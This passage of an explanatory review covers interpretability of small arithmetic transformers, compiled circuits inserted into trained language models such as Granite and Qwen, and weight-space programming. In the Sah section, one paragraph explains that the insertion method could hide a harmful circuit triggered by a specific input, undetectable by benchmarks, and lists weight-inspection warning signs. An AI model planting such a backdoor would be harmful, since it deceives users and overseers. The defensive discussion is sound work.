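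*BlockCert* (2025) takes up the problem of accumulating errors in a real language model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It replaces blocks of the model with extracted versions and bounds the difference in the final output by

ε₀L₁L₂…L_m + ε₁L₂…L_m + … + ε_m

Here ε_i is the error in block i, L_i is the most that block can magnify a difference in its input, and m is the number of the last block. If each of ten later blocks could double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem behind this formula. But the errors entered into the formula were measured on a set of prompts, and the limits on magnification are partly assumed, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for every input.

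## How the new model uses addition parts to subtract

A mixed model could subtract accurately without using the copied addition circuit, because training could have built a separate subtraction circuit out of the weights that started at random. To check, Quirke and colleagues ablated the nodes of a six-digit model one at a time and recorded which questions it then got wrong. They divided the questions into three classes: addition, subtraction with a positive answer, and subtraction with a negative answer.

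The model used 96 nodes, and 48 of these were inserted nodes from the addition model. Most of the inserted nodes affected subtraction as well as addition:

| Question class | Inserted nodes that affect it | Other nodes that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 of 48 (88%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 of 48 (83%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 of 48 (60%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

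The counts for the other nodes are the totals minus the inserted ones. On average, an inserted node affects 2.3 classes and any other node affects 1.5. The 60% figure for negative answers partly reflects that this class needs fewer nodes of any kind. Inserted nodes make up 55% of the nodes used for negative answers, compared with 57% for positive answers and 69% for addition.

A separate map shows 98 used nodes instead of 96 and labels 39 of the 48 inserted ones as polysemantic, meaning here that they serve more than one class. If both counts describe the same model, 24 inserted nodes serve all three classes, 15 serve two and 9 serve one.

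Training one network on both operations might be enough to produce this sharing, even without the copying. The copying did give the researchers a starting point for their analysis, because they already knew what the inserted nodes had done before they were copied.

### Following one digit

The hundreds digit is a good place to see the sharing at work. The model predicts it at A3, the position of the thousands digit it has just written. In the map of a sample model with four heads per layer, all four first-layer heads have a job there:

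- H1 and H2 attend to the two hundreds digits. In the addition model such heads supplied SA, and now they supply SA, MD and ND, the digit differences in the two directions.
- H0 attends to the two tens digits and supplies the carry or borrow.
- H3 attends to the operator and to the sign at the front of the answer.

The first three heads started with weights from the addition model. H3, which had no counterpart in that model, performs the one task that addition does not require. A spare head is not essential, though, since some mixed models with only three heads per layer are also highly accurate.

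Suppose the hundreds digits are 6 and 2 and the tens digits are 5 and 7. The same four digits can lead to three different results:

| | 300650+100270 | 300650−100270 | 100650−300270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 400920 | 200380 | −199620 |
| From 6 and 2 | SA = 8 | MD = 4 | ND = 6 |
| From 5 and 7 | Carry | Borrow | No borrow |
| Hundreds digit | 8+1 = 9 | 4−1 = 3 | 6 |

H1 and H2 cannot select the right result because they are in the first layer, where heads read only the original tokens and cannot use H3's information about the operator. Quirke and colleagues therefore proposed that these heads pass on all three results, 8, 4 and 6, for every question. The MLP layers then select one using the information from H3. If the question has a plus sign, that information is enough, because sums are never negative here. After a minus sign, the model also needs the sign of the answer, which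 it has already written by this point.

To supply MD and ND, these heads must preserve which digit came from which number, which SA did not require. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a head can give the two digits equal attention and blend them, even though 6 and 2 then look almost the same as 2 and 6. In subtraction, the first pair gives 4 and the second gives 6. The heads could keep the digits distinct by, for example, giving them unequal attention or dividing them between H1 and H2. If the addition heads did not already do this, training had to change them.

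Some of the nodes that detected carries changed in a similar way. For the tens digits 5 and 7, H0 has to support three answers at once: 5+7 carries, 5−7 needs a borrow, and 7−5 does not. No carry or borrow can reach the units digit, and in the sample map H0 reads the operator and the sign instead when the model predicts that digit.

Addition and subtraction also share parts at positions before the equals sign. At D′1, the head that computes the carry state of the tens pair now also compares the two tens digits. The model needs these comparisons for borrows and for the sign of the answer. The researchers found both the three-way comparison and the yes-or-no test GT in all their mixed models, and the same node usually does both.

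One part of the sign calculation has no equivalent in the addition algorithm, and a neat description of subtraction with borrows would omit it. The mixed models use a calculation made at the first token, after only one digit of input. Quirke and colleagues suggest that it is a guess about the sign, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is probably the larger of the two. With random digits, a leading 9 makes a positive answer about 95% likely. The guess is sometimes wrong, so other nodes have to correct it.

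### How the model selects the operation

In 2024 the selection step was a hypothesis. Quirke and colleagues had found that at each answer digit one head attends to both the operator and the sign. They believed these heads pass on enough information for the MLP layers to identify the class of the question and select the matching result. Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not how the rest of the model uses that information, and the patching experiments in the 2024 paper tested only the addition algorithm.

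The same kind of experiment could test whether H3 controls the choice. An experimenter could record H3's output at A3 on 300650+100270 and substitute it for H3's output at A3 on 300650−100270. If H3 controls the choice, the model's hundreds digit should change from 3 to 9.

A change to 9 would still be consistent with two explanations. H1 and H2 may supply all three results, as the researchers proposed, or they may supply only the digits 6 and 2, with the MLP layers computing the one result that matches the operator. Ablating these heads would reduce accuracy on all three classes of question in either case. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by checking whether 8, 4 and 6 all appear in the residual stream on a single question.

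Subtractions with positive answers and those with negative answers can use the same comparison of digits to determine borrows. When the first digit of a pair is smaller, as with 5 and 7, the pair needs a borrow if the answer is positive but not if it is negative. When the first digit is larger, the reverse is true. Quirke and colleagues therefore define a single comparison for both classes, which records whether the first digit is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. This comparison does not determine the carry in addition, because 5+7 carries and 1+3 does not, although the first digit is smaller in both pairs. A node that also serves addition must keep more information about the digits.

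The reuse figures also depend on the size of the unit that researchers count. An MLP layer at one position counts as a single node, even though two operations could use different neurons inside it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked at individual MLP neurons in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. They scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the sub-tasks at one digit position, such as 7+1 in the units. The 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition and the 100 highest for subtraction overlapped by an average of 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds.

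Baeumel and colleagues conclude that addition and subtraction rely on mostly distinct neurons. The overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer with many thousands would have hardly any in common. Their comparison used only questions without carries or borrows, so it covers just the basic digit calculations, which the small mixed models share most clearly between the two operations. Extensive sharing of nodes in a small model is therefore no reason to expect a large language model to add and subtract with the same neurons.

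### What single ablations can miss

Quirke and colleagues found the mixed model's useful nodes by ablating them one at a time, which can miss nodes that have backups. Suppose two heads can each signal to the last layer that a borrow is due, and one signal is enough. Disabling either head alone leaves every answer correct because the other still supplies the borrow, so neither head is identified as useful. A test that keeps only the identified nodes then disables both heads, and the model gets every question that needs this borrow wrong.

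Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe an arrangement like A and B's as an OR gate, because the next component works with input from either source. They show that methods based on removing components cannot recover all the inputs of an OR gate. In the ideal case, a search that restores each component before removing the next finds none of them. If the search instead leaves A out while testing B, it finds that B matters but has already discarded A.

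The reverse experiment can find both A and B. It starts from a run with the wrong internal activity and restores the right activity one component at a time. Restoring either A or B repairs the borrow. But this method has the opposite weakness, because it misses components that work only together. If the last layer needs both a digit and a borrow, restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of experiment.

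Their analysis also shows that a map can be incomplete even when it gives high accuracy. A complete map includes every input to each OR gate, but a circuit can reproduce the model's answers with only one of them. If a map listed A but not B, a model reduced to the mapped nodes could still answer every question correctly.

This kind of redundancy does occur in larger models. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57. Eight backup heads take over much of their work. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage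 as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be unable to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their remedy is to remove the known heads first and then test every other head again. With S for the set of known heads and u for a candidate, the score is

score(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u while S is present

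A head scores about 0 if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both cases. A backup head scores high because it matters much more once the heads it can replace are gone.

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced S with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore finds backups for a particular set of heads, not just heads that become important whenever the model is damaged.

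The method also takes few enough tests to be practical on a mixed model. A six-digit model with three layers and four heads per layer has 15 components at each of the 21 positions from which it makes or prepares predictions, which gives 315 nodes and 49,455 pairs of nodes. Testing every pair would find any backup that replaces a single node, but there are more than five million sets of three. Removing a known set and then retesting the other nodes takes at most 315 tests per set. An experimenter could remove the mapped borrow nodes first, then look for replacements among the more than 200 nodes left off the map after single ablations.

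### Which checks have to be repeated

The evidence for the addition model applied to one set of weights, which training on subtraction then changed. A head that had passed a patching test for SA now has to support MD and ND as well, and later parts of the model have to choose among the results. The old test cannot show that the new head still adds correctly, or that the model always selects that head's sum when the question contains a plus sign. Restoring the copied weights at regular intervals during training made the model less accurate, so the researchers could not simply hold them in place.

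A new check also has to cover more cases. In six-digit addition, the digit pairs can have 2 × 3⁵ = 486 patterns of carry states. In subtraction, the first digit in each of the six pairs can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the second, which makes 3⁶ = 729 patterns. Of these, 364 give a positive answer, 364 give a negative answer, and one gives zero.

Research on language models suggests that after further training, an old map of a model's circuit is most likely to be out of date in the connections between nodes and in the middle and later layers. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematical tasks, including addition and subtraction, and extracted the circuit at each stage. In the three tasks they highlight, the connections changed two to three times as much as the nodes. Most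 of the new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed little.

The mixed models fit this pattern fairly well. Most of the inserted nodes are still used for addition, and the first-layer heads still attend to the same pairs of digits, but later parts of the model have to combine their outputs in a new way. A list of important nodes can therefore stay more accurate through training than a description of what passes between them. Wang and colleagues studied much larger models that already had some mathematical ability, so their ratio is at most a rough guide to what happens in a small adder.

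How much of a circuit survives may also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares two methods in language models: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Models kept less of their original circuit as they improved at the new task, and the loss was steeper with supervised fine-tuning. At the best score on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit. The mixed models also learned from correct answers, but a fifth of their training questions were additions, so training also favored preserving that ability.

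The earlier analysis of the addition circuit still made the second analysis easier. Quirke and colleagues knew which heads had supplied SA, so they could test whether the same heads now supplied MD and ND. They also added descriptions of the subtraction sub-tasks to their search software. However, relying on an earlier analysis can lead researchers to overlook parts it did not cover.

In 2024, the researchers found the same sub-tasks in all seven of their mixed models with copied weights, but they did not call any of these models known-good. They did not yet understand how the model represents the three possible results and the choice of operation in the residual stream, or how the MLP layers combine them.

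## Adding exact circuits to a trained language model without training

Quirke and colleagues put their addition circuit into a model with random weights and then trained the whole model. In a language model that is already trained, any change that helps with arithmetic can make the model worse at handling text. Sah calculated the weights of circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication, added them to two trained language models, and did not train the circuits or the models afterwards.

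Earlier methods used training to connect compiled arithmetic to a language model. Sah reports that in 2024 Weng and colleagues connected compiled neural networks (CoNNs) to a language model by training small added parts called adapters. Vergara-Browne and Soto's Tracr-Injection (2025) reserves some directions of the residual stream for a compiled program, then trains the model to imitate that program.

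The output of a compiler such as Tracr does not fit a current language model without changes. Tracr produces weights for a transformer that has constant terms in its MLP layers, a fixed code for each position, and no normalization, the step that rescales the residual vector before each part of a layer. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, the two hosts in Sah's main experiments, differ from that transformer in all three respects.

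### Making room in the residual stream

Both hosts have a residual vector with 2,560 entries, and they use every direction in that space to process ordinary text. In one comparison, Sah cleared some of Granite's existing directions to make room for the circuit. The arithmetic worked 97.5% of the time, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,742.8.

Sah's method makes the vector longer instead, by 1,140 entries in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit stores its digits, carries and flags in the new entries. The host's original weights do not read or write these entries, so the circuit and the host interact only through the final token scores and the normalization.

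The normalization divides every entry by the root mean square of the vector:

z_i → w_i z_i / √((z_1² + … + z_D²) / D)

Here D is the number of entries and w_i is the trained weight for entry i. Adding the circuit to Granite raises D from 2,560 to 3,700, but the circuit's entries are small and barely change the sum of squares. The divisor therefore shrinks, so the original entries come out about 1.20 times too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying their weights w_i by √(2560/3700), about 0.83.

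Without that correction, Granite's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 76.7% to 57.5%. Qwen's fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

### Cancelling the normalization factor

The circuit's values go through the same normalization, which multiplies them by a factor that depends on the whole vector, including everything the text contributes. This factor varies more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might reach the next layer as 0.7 or as 70. Sah therefore stores a reference value of 1 beside the 7. Normalization multiplies both numbers by the same unknown factor, so their ratio is still 7.

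Transformers have no division step, so Sah builds one out of MLP units. Each unit in these models multiplies two quantities, after passing one of them through the function SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s)). Let r be the reference and v the value after normalization. A unit with scale a contributes

SiLU(−ar) × (−av) = (v/r) × t² / (e^t + 1), where t = ar

The last factor peaks at about 0.48 and drops below 0.005 when t is less than 0.1 or more than 10, so only units whose scale suits the size of the reference contribute much.

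Sah uses a row of such units, each with a scale about 1.73 times the previous one's. If the normalization makes r and v 1.73 times larger, every unit contributes what its neighbor contributed before, and the total stays the same. For any r that the row covers, the last factors add up to about 1.495, so multiplying the total by 0.669 gives v/r with an error below 0.001%.

Computing carries requires a yes-or-no test as well as a ratio. The adder based on Cho and colleagues' design used constants for this test, as in ReLU(t − 4). Here the reference r replaces the constant, so a digit sum x has reached 10 if x − 9.5r is positive, whatever the factor. But the size of that difference still depends on the factor. Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can give a clean 0 or 1 for every factor, because its output approaches 0 as the factor does.

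Two layers are enough. The first outputs a positive number p if the difference is positive, and almost 0 if it is negative. The second uses the row of units to divide p by itself. The result is 1 if p is large enough for some of the units to respond, and almost 0 otherwise.

### Moving digits between tokens

Granite's attention heads encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that grow along the text, a method called RoPE. The score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. For a head that should fetch from one exact distance, the score at a distance δ tokens off target is proportional to

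S(δ) = Σ_m w_m cos(δ ω_m)

The ω_m are the rotation speeds, and the weights w_m add up to 1, so the score S is 1 at the target position. Granite rotates slowly because it has to handle long texts, so with only positive weights the score at other positions never drops below 0.61, and the head mixes in digits from the wrong places. Sah makes some of the weights negative, which keeps S at −0.355 or lower at every position 1 to 1,024 tokens away from the target.

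Tokens outside a calculation have keys of zero, so they score 0. When a head has nothing to fetch, these tokens outscore the digits at wrong distances and contribute nothing. A head fetches each digit together with its reference value, so the receiving position can cancel the sending position's factor.

In Qwen, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, and Sah leaves those unchanged. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running memory instead of attending to every earlier token. They also contain a short convolution that combines each token with the three before it. Sah sets the added memory to clear completely at every step, which leaves only the convolution, and chains several of these convolutions to reach up to nine tokens back. The layer also applies SiLU to the values, so the circuit sends each value twice with opposite signs and subtracts the results to recover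 it, because SiLU(u) − SiLU(−u) = u.

### Reading and writing numbers in the host's format

Granite groups up to three digits into a token, so it can split numbers of up to six digits in 51 patterns, and the circuit must handle all of them.

The format of the answer also mattered. An early version of the Granite circuit wrote one digit per token and got 99.42% of the test problems right, but Granite's score on the first 60 problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. The circuit had computed the right result in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. Granite then misread the result, for example as a decimal, because its training text rarely splits numbers into single digits. When Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in standard chunks, the score rose to 70.00%.

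Because Qwen uses one table both to read tokens and to score them, the marks that identify a digit for the circuit also raise that digit's score when the model chooses its next token. Sah stores each mark twice and gives the copies opposite weights in the final normalization, so they cancel unless the circuit writes to one of them.

On ordinary text the circuit must output exactly zero. It responds only to expressions such as 345 + 678 = and not to longer chains, decimals, amounts after a dollar sign or numbers with more than six digits. Otherwise, a guard value pushes the circuit's gates so far below zero that the computer rounds their output to zero. Sah tested 10,534 texts that should not trigger the arithmetic, 5,000 of them from real collections of text, and neither circuit responded to any. The guard also rejects some valid questions, such as 888+-25= typed without spaces, where the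 tokenizer does not separate the signs as the circuit requires.

Someone could use the same method to hide a harmful circuit that activates only on a particular input. Sah warns that benchmark scores and perplexity cannot reliably reveal such a circuit, and recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models. Warning signs include matrices larger than the official configuration specifies and very large negative constants in the gates.

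### Accuracy on six-digit arithmetic

The circuits add and subtract positive and negative integers of up to six digits. They multiply as long as the highest powers of ten in the two factors add up to five or less, as in 345 × 6,789, where the powers are 2 and 3. Sah tested them on 1,200 new problems, with the models running in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format:

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
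| Unmodified model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Digits written by the circuit | 99.17% | 100% |
| First whole number in the reply | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| The same, with no decimals after it | 90.75% | 99.50% |

After the last digit, the circuit returns control to the host model. Granite sometimes then writes a decimal point and more digits, which makes a correct answer wrong. This happened mostly with problems given on their own; 98.25% of Granite's answers to problems inside a sentence passed the strictest check. In a larger test with eight ways of writing the problem, the scores were 94.07% and 96.60%.

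For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning raised the first model's score from 24.7% to 42.2% but lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 61.7%. In the same table, the models with circuits score 96.7% and 99.7%. Qwen's drop suggests a poor training run of 400 steps rather than a limit of fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence against training. The fine-tuned models also never continued a sentence fluently after an answer, whereas the models with circuits did so in 98% and 100% of 50 tests.

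Sah also removed parts of the method one at a time. With a single gate scale instead of the whole row, arithmetic accuracy fell to 8.3% in Granite and 20.0% in Qwen. Both scores were well below those of the unmodified models because the broken circuit still overrode the host model's answers. With only positive weights in the position scores, Granite's accuracy fell to 15.0%. When the added DeltaNet memory kept old values, Qwen's accuracy fell to 51.1%.

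### Rounding in 16-bit formats

The Granite circuit's remaining errors disappear when its arithmetic runs in 32 bits. Bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) notes that compiled circuits using bfloat16 can therefore represent every integer from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every integer beyond that range. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even integers, so 257 rounds to 256.

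Smaller numbers can also lead to errors if a calculation produces fractions along the way, as Sah's division does. Sah proves that for totals up to 81, the error in 32-bit arithmetic stays below 0.15, well under the 0.5 needed to change a carry. In bfloat16 the worst-case error is 1.43, and the guarantee holds only for totals up to 28. The proof therefore does not guarantee Qwen's perfect score in bfloat16, which is a test result.

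Rounding also limits division, which the main circuits don't include. A separate eight-layer divider answered all 10,000 test problems correctly in 32-bit arithmetic but only 56.1% in bfloat16.

### Cost and effects on language

The Granite circuit has 1.33 million non-zero weights and the Qwen circuit 2.39 million, less than 0.06% of each host model's parameter count. Storing them in the ordinary way wastes memory because the residual vector is longer, so every matrix that reads from or writes to it needs more rows or columns, nearly all zeros. Granite grows from 3.66 to 7.23 billion parameters this way. Sah avoids this by running the circuit's non-zero weights beside the original matrices, which raises memory use only from 6.83 to 7.89 GiB for Granite and from 7.94 to 10.65 GiB for Qwen. With the circuits, Granite takes 36% longer to process a 2,048-token text and Qwen 49% longer.

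The effects on language were small. Over 4,392 questions on reasoning, science and medicine, accuracy changed from 56.47% to 56.92% in Granite and from 66.14% to 66.37% in Qwen. The gain on GSM8K was at most one percentage point, even though the models could now calculate almost perfectly. The arithmetic in grade-school problems is probably easy enough that most mistakes have other causes.

Moving the method to another model requires some calibration. Sah sets the scales using typical sizes of the host's residual vectors, which can be measured on a few sentences of text. Calibrating on 16 news sentences that contained no digits gave an accuracy of 97.0% in Granite and 99.7% in Qwen.

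Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, needed more changes. Its top 18 layers reuse keys and values from lower layers, so a circuit placed there loses its own keys and values. A simple logic circuit passed only 47.9% of its tests in those layers but all of them in the lowest 19, after Sah adjusted it for Gemma's additional normalization steps. Sah has not yet put the full arithmetic circuit into Gemma.

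### A processor in added layers

A designer can build a general processor and let the model run programs on it, instead of building a circuit for each operation. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) places one in 11 new layers in front of the 32 original layers of Qwen 3.5 4B. A compiler calculated all the new weights. The processor follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and can run programs written in C.

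The Gated DeltaNet layers serve as its memory. Each head keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token. Park (2026), in *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델*, gives the rule as

S_t = α S_{t−1} + β k (v − α S_{t−1}ᵀ k)ᵀ

The gate α controls how much of the old matrix is kept, β sets the strength of the write, k is the key and v is the new value. In ordinary use, the layer blends and fades its contents. Agrawal sets α and β to 1 and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each key selects one row. A write changes that row to old + (v − old) = v and leaves the other rows as they were. A query of the same form reads the row back exactly. Sah's circuit needs no memory, so it uses the same type of layer with the gate set to 0.

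To calculate something, Qwen writes a request in the format it learned for calling outside tools, and the processor layers write the reply. The processor runs while the model generates tokens. One token selects a memory row, the next carries the value to store, and another ends the instruction. According to Park, C programs need between 1.0 and 1.55 tokens per instruction. The layers rely on a small driver program, which loads the processor's basic software into the memory and hides these tokens from Qwen's own layers.

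Agrawal reports these scores on three sets of arithmetic questions:

| Question set | Qwen alone | Qwen with a Python tool | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Long chains of both | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

Each set has only 40 questions, and the scores of Qwenputer and the Python tool always differ by one question. The processor ran 18 million instructions without an error, so the remaining mistakes may come from how Qwen sets up a calculation or reports its result, which neither the processor nor Python can correct.

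Unlike Sah's fixed circuits, a processor can repeat a step as often as necessary and run new programs without new weights. But it uses tokens for work that a fixed circuit does while writing the answer. The model file also grows to 18.8 GB, more than twice its original size.

Larger programs require far more tokens. In QwenPU, Agrawal added a vector arithmetic unit to the processor and ran a tiny story-writing language model with 260,000 parameters on it. Chawla and Dhiman report that the host had to generate about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story, or roughly 25,000 per character.

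### Compiling a trained network directly

Chawla and Dhiman reduced the number of host tokens needed per character to one by compiling a story-writing network into added layers, without a processor in between. Quirke and colleagues also inserted a network that had learned its task from examples, but they trained it further after inserting it. Chawla and Dhiman did not, so tests of the original network still apply as long as the inserted copy gives the same output.

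They designed the small network around the limits of bfloat16. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its total input z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can compute this when z and θ are integers:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

No intermediate value may exceed 256. If z lies between l and u, the largest intermediate value is u − θ + 1. A mirrored version, which tests whether z is below θ, has a largest value of θ − l. The two maxima sum to u − l + 1, so if u − l is at most 511, at least one of them is at most 256 and the compiler can use that version. Chawla and Dhiman kept every neuron within this limit by training the network with small integer weights and limiting the number of inputs to each neuron.

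The inserted network matched the standalone one in every test, including runs of 300 characters. The host, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, gave the same replies as before to 15 of 16 prompts. But the restrictions made the network worse at predicting text. It needed 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the original version of the model that QwenPU runs. The characters in its own stories also become inconsistent within a few sentences.

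Its file is also large, at 18.1 GB with the 0.8-billion-parameter host. A version for the 4-billion-parameter host that QwenPU uses takes about 56 GB, more than twice QwenPU's 26.7 GB.

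## Where hand-built arithmetic falls short of learned behaviour

Every hand-built adder has a maximum number length, beyond which its answers can be wrong from the first digit. The construction by Cho and colleagues, for example, needs a separate label for each column. If a designer ran out of labels and gave the thousands column the same one as the units, then in 4007+1005 the pair head would fetch 7, 5, 4 and 1 along with the start marker. Multiplying their average, 3.4, by the value weight of 3 gives 10.2, so the model would write 0 for the units digit instead of 2.

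Learned adders usually have a length limit too. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports that a small two-layer transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got every 100-digit sum wrong, while a network of a different design learned the exact carry rule. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers struggle with longer sums even in binary unless they get index hints, which help them match up the columns. Cho and colleagues' labels also help models match up columns, and they let trained models add numbers far longer than any in their training data.

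Other remedies change only the training. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on reversed addition performed poorly on numbers longer than those in their training data, but models also trained on related tasks with longer inputs could often add numbers as long as those inputs. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), longer training was associated with success on longer numbers.

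The designer of a hand-built adder can at least calculate its digit limit in advance. By Cho and colleagues' formula, adding only two entries to each vector raises the limit from 126 digits to 254.

The restriction to particular operations and formats is harder to remove. Sah's circuits respond only to expressions such as 345 + 678 =. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, learned to use one general addition mechanism for hours, days and months too, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). It first computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to the right cycle. To find the month six months after August, for example, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, then 14 − 12 = 2, which is February.

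### Tasks without a known algorithm

Setting weights by hand requires a method that someone can state. Language models can now set weights this way too, which makes the requirement easier to test. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab introduced the term weight-space programming for this. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, from a description in words and without training.

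Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a 20,486-weight network that scored 517 at a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra had to write all the weights in a single reply, without tools, and its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. In the original experiment, a network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards, scored only 25. That baseline was probably weak, since other researchers have reported about 679 with well-tuned PPO, although their scoring may differ.

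Astra did more than recall a known network. Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, neither of which exists elsewhere. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, whereas the network for the standard game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0 on the upside-down one.

The standard Breakout network works like a short program and has only 815 nonzero weights. Two units track the ball's direction, four compute where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two language models independently translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

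Nobody can write a program for recognising a handwritten 9 that is as short as the one for addition. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to classify images of handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. They recognised 0s and 1s fairly well (74% to 86%) but 9s poorly (17% to 23%). A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82.0% right, and a trained network of the same shape got 96.7%. Part of this gap exists because both of the better methods used the training images, while Astra saw none.

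Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, used four-option multiple-choice science questions, which depend on many separate facts. Guessing scores 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 36.1% when it had to write the weights of a two-layer transformer. When it could design its own model, it stored one written fact in each row of a table and reached 54.4% after four rounds of improvement.

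Writing weights did better here than training from scratch. The best small network that Ok and Lee trained on 3,358 questions reached 32.7%. But Claude could draw on facts it had learned from text, which the small network had never seen. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 82.1% after pretraining and fine-tuning.

Editing a trained model can use what the model has already learned. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models received 16 examples of a task and edited another model's weights, typically changing less than 1% of them. Finished edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning on the same examples, but they did not carry over to other wordings of the prompt.

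*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) also found a large difference between writing networks from scratch, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 out of 1, and repairing existing ones, where it scored 0.40. The writing tasks include moving a working logic circuit from a simple network into a larger language model, which is similar to what Quirke and colleagues did with addition.

If nobody knows an algorithm, researchers can also look for one in a trained network, as Quirke and colleagues did through experiments. Language models cannot yet do this reliably from the weights alone. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained image classifiers, and it correctly found that one network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. After Ahmed reordered the outputs, the model still found the two groups but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It seems to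 have relied on a well-known dataset's usual class order.

### Training after the weights are written

One possible advantage of a network over a program is that training might improve the network further. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested this on 20 families of unpublished games. Language models received each game's source code with about half the levels removed. They had to set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network without training or search, and could revise them up to three times after seeing how the network played.

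The written weights generalised better than learned ones. On the hidden levels, networks written by GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 56% of attempts. When Lehmann trained the same network on the levels the language models had seen, it succeeded in at most 11%. The difference was larger when only a game's appearance changed. On levels it had trained on, one learned network fell from 92% to 13%, while Astra's written networks lost about one percentage point.

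These results count against the idea that hand-set weights are always narrower than learned ones. But Lehmann points out that the comparison reflects a difference in information, because the writers could read the rules in the source code, while the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per game. When training also covered the hidden levels, the same network solved 90% of them. Where the rules are available, an ordinary program works better still. Python programs by the four strongest language models solved 97% to 100%.

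Lehmann then took 18 written networks, by three language models for six games, and trained them further with PPO. For comparison, he also added random noise to the weights, measured relative to the typical size of the weights in each part of the network:

| Change to the written weights | Success on hidden levels |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Noise of one part in 10 million | 31% |
| Noise of one part in 10,000 | 5% |
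| PPO, up to the first checkpoint | 4% |
| Random change as large as PPO's | 6% |

The run lasted 300,000 steps, with the first checkpoint after 16,000, and success had fallen to about 1% by the end of the run. A random change of the same size as PPO's update did about as much damage, so the update's direction was not the main problem. Smaller steps helped. Networks trained with a simpler method and small steps kept a success rate of 22% to 25%.

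Lehmann also asked the three language models for weights that could withstand noise. Two succeeded, and their networks tolerated about 10,000 times more noise than before. But PPO's first update on these networks was 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of their success.

The number of networks overstates the breadth of the evidence, because most of the written networks that worked before training were for just three or four of the games. The games also rewarded only completing a level, which makes learning difficult. Lehmann did not test training on correct answers, the method used for the addition models.

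### Why hand-set weights may resist training

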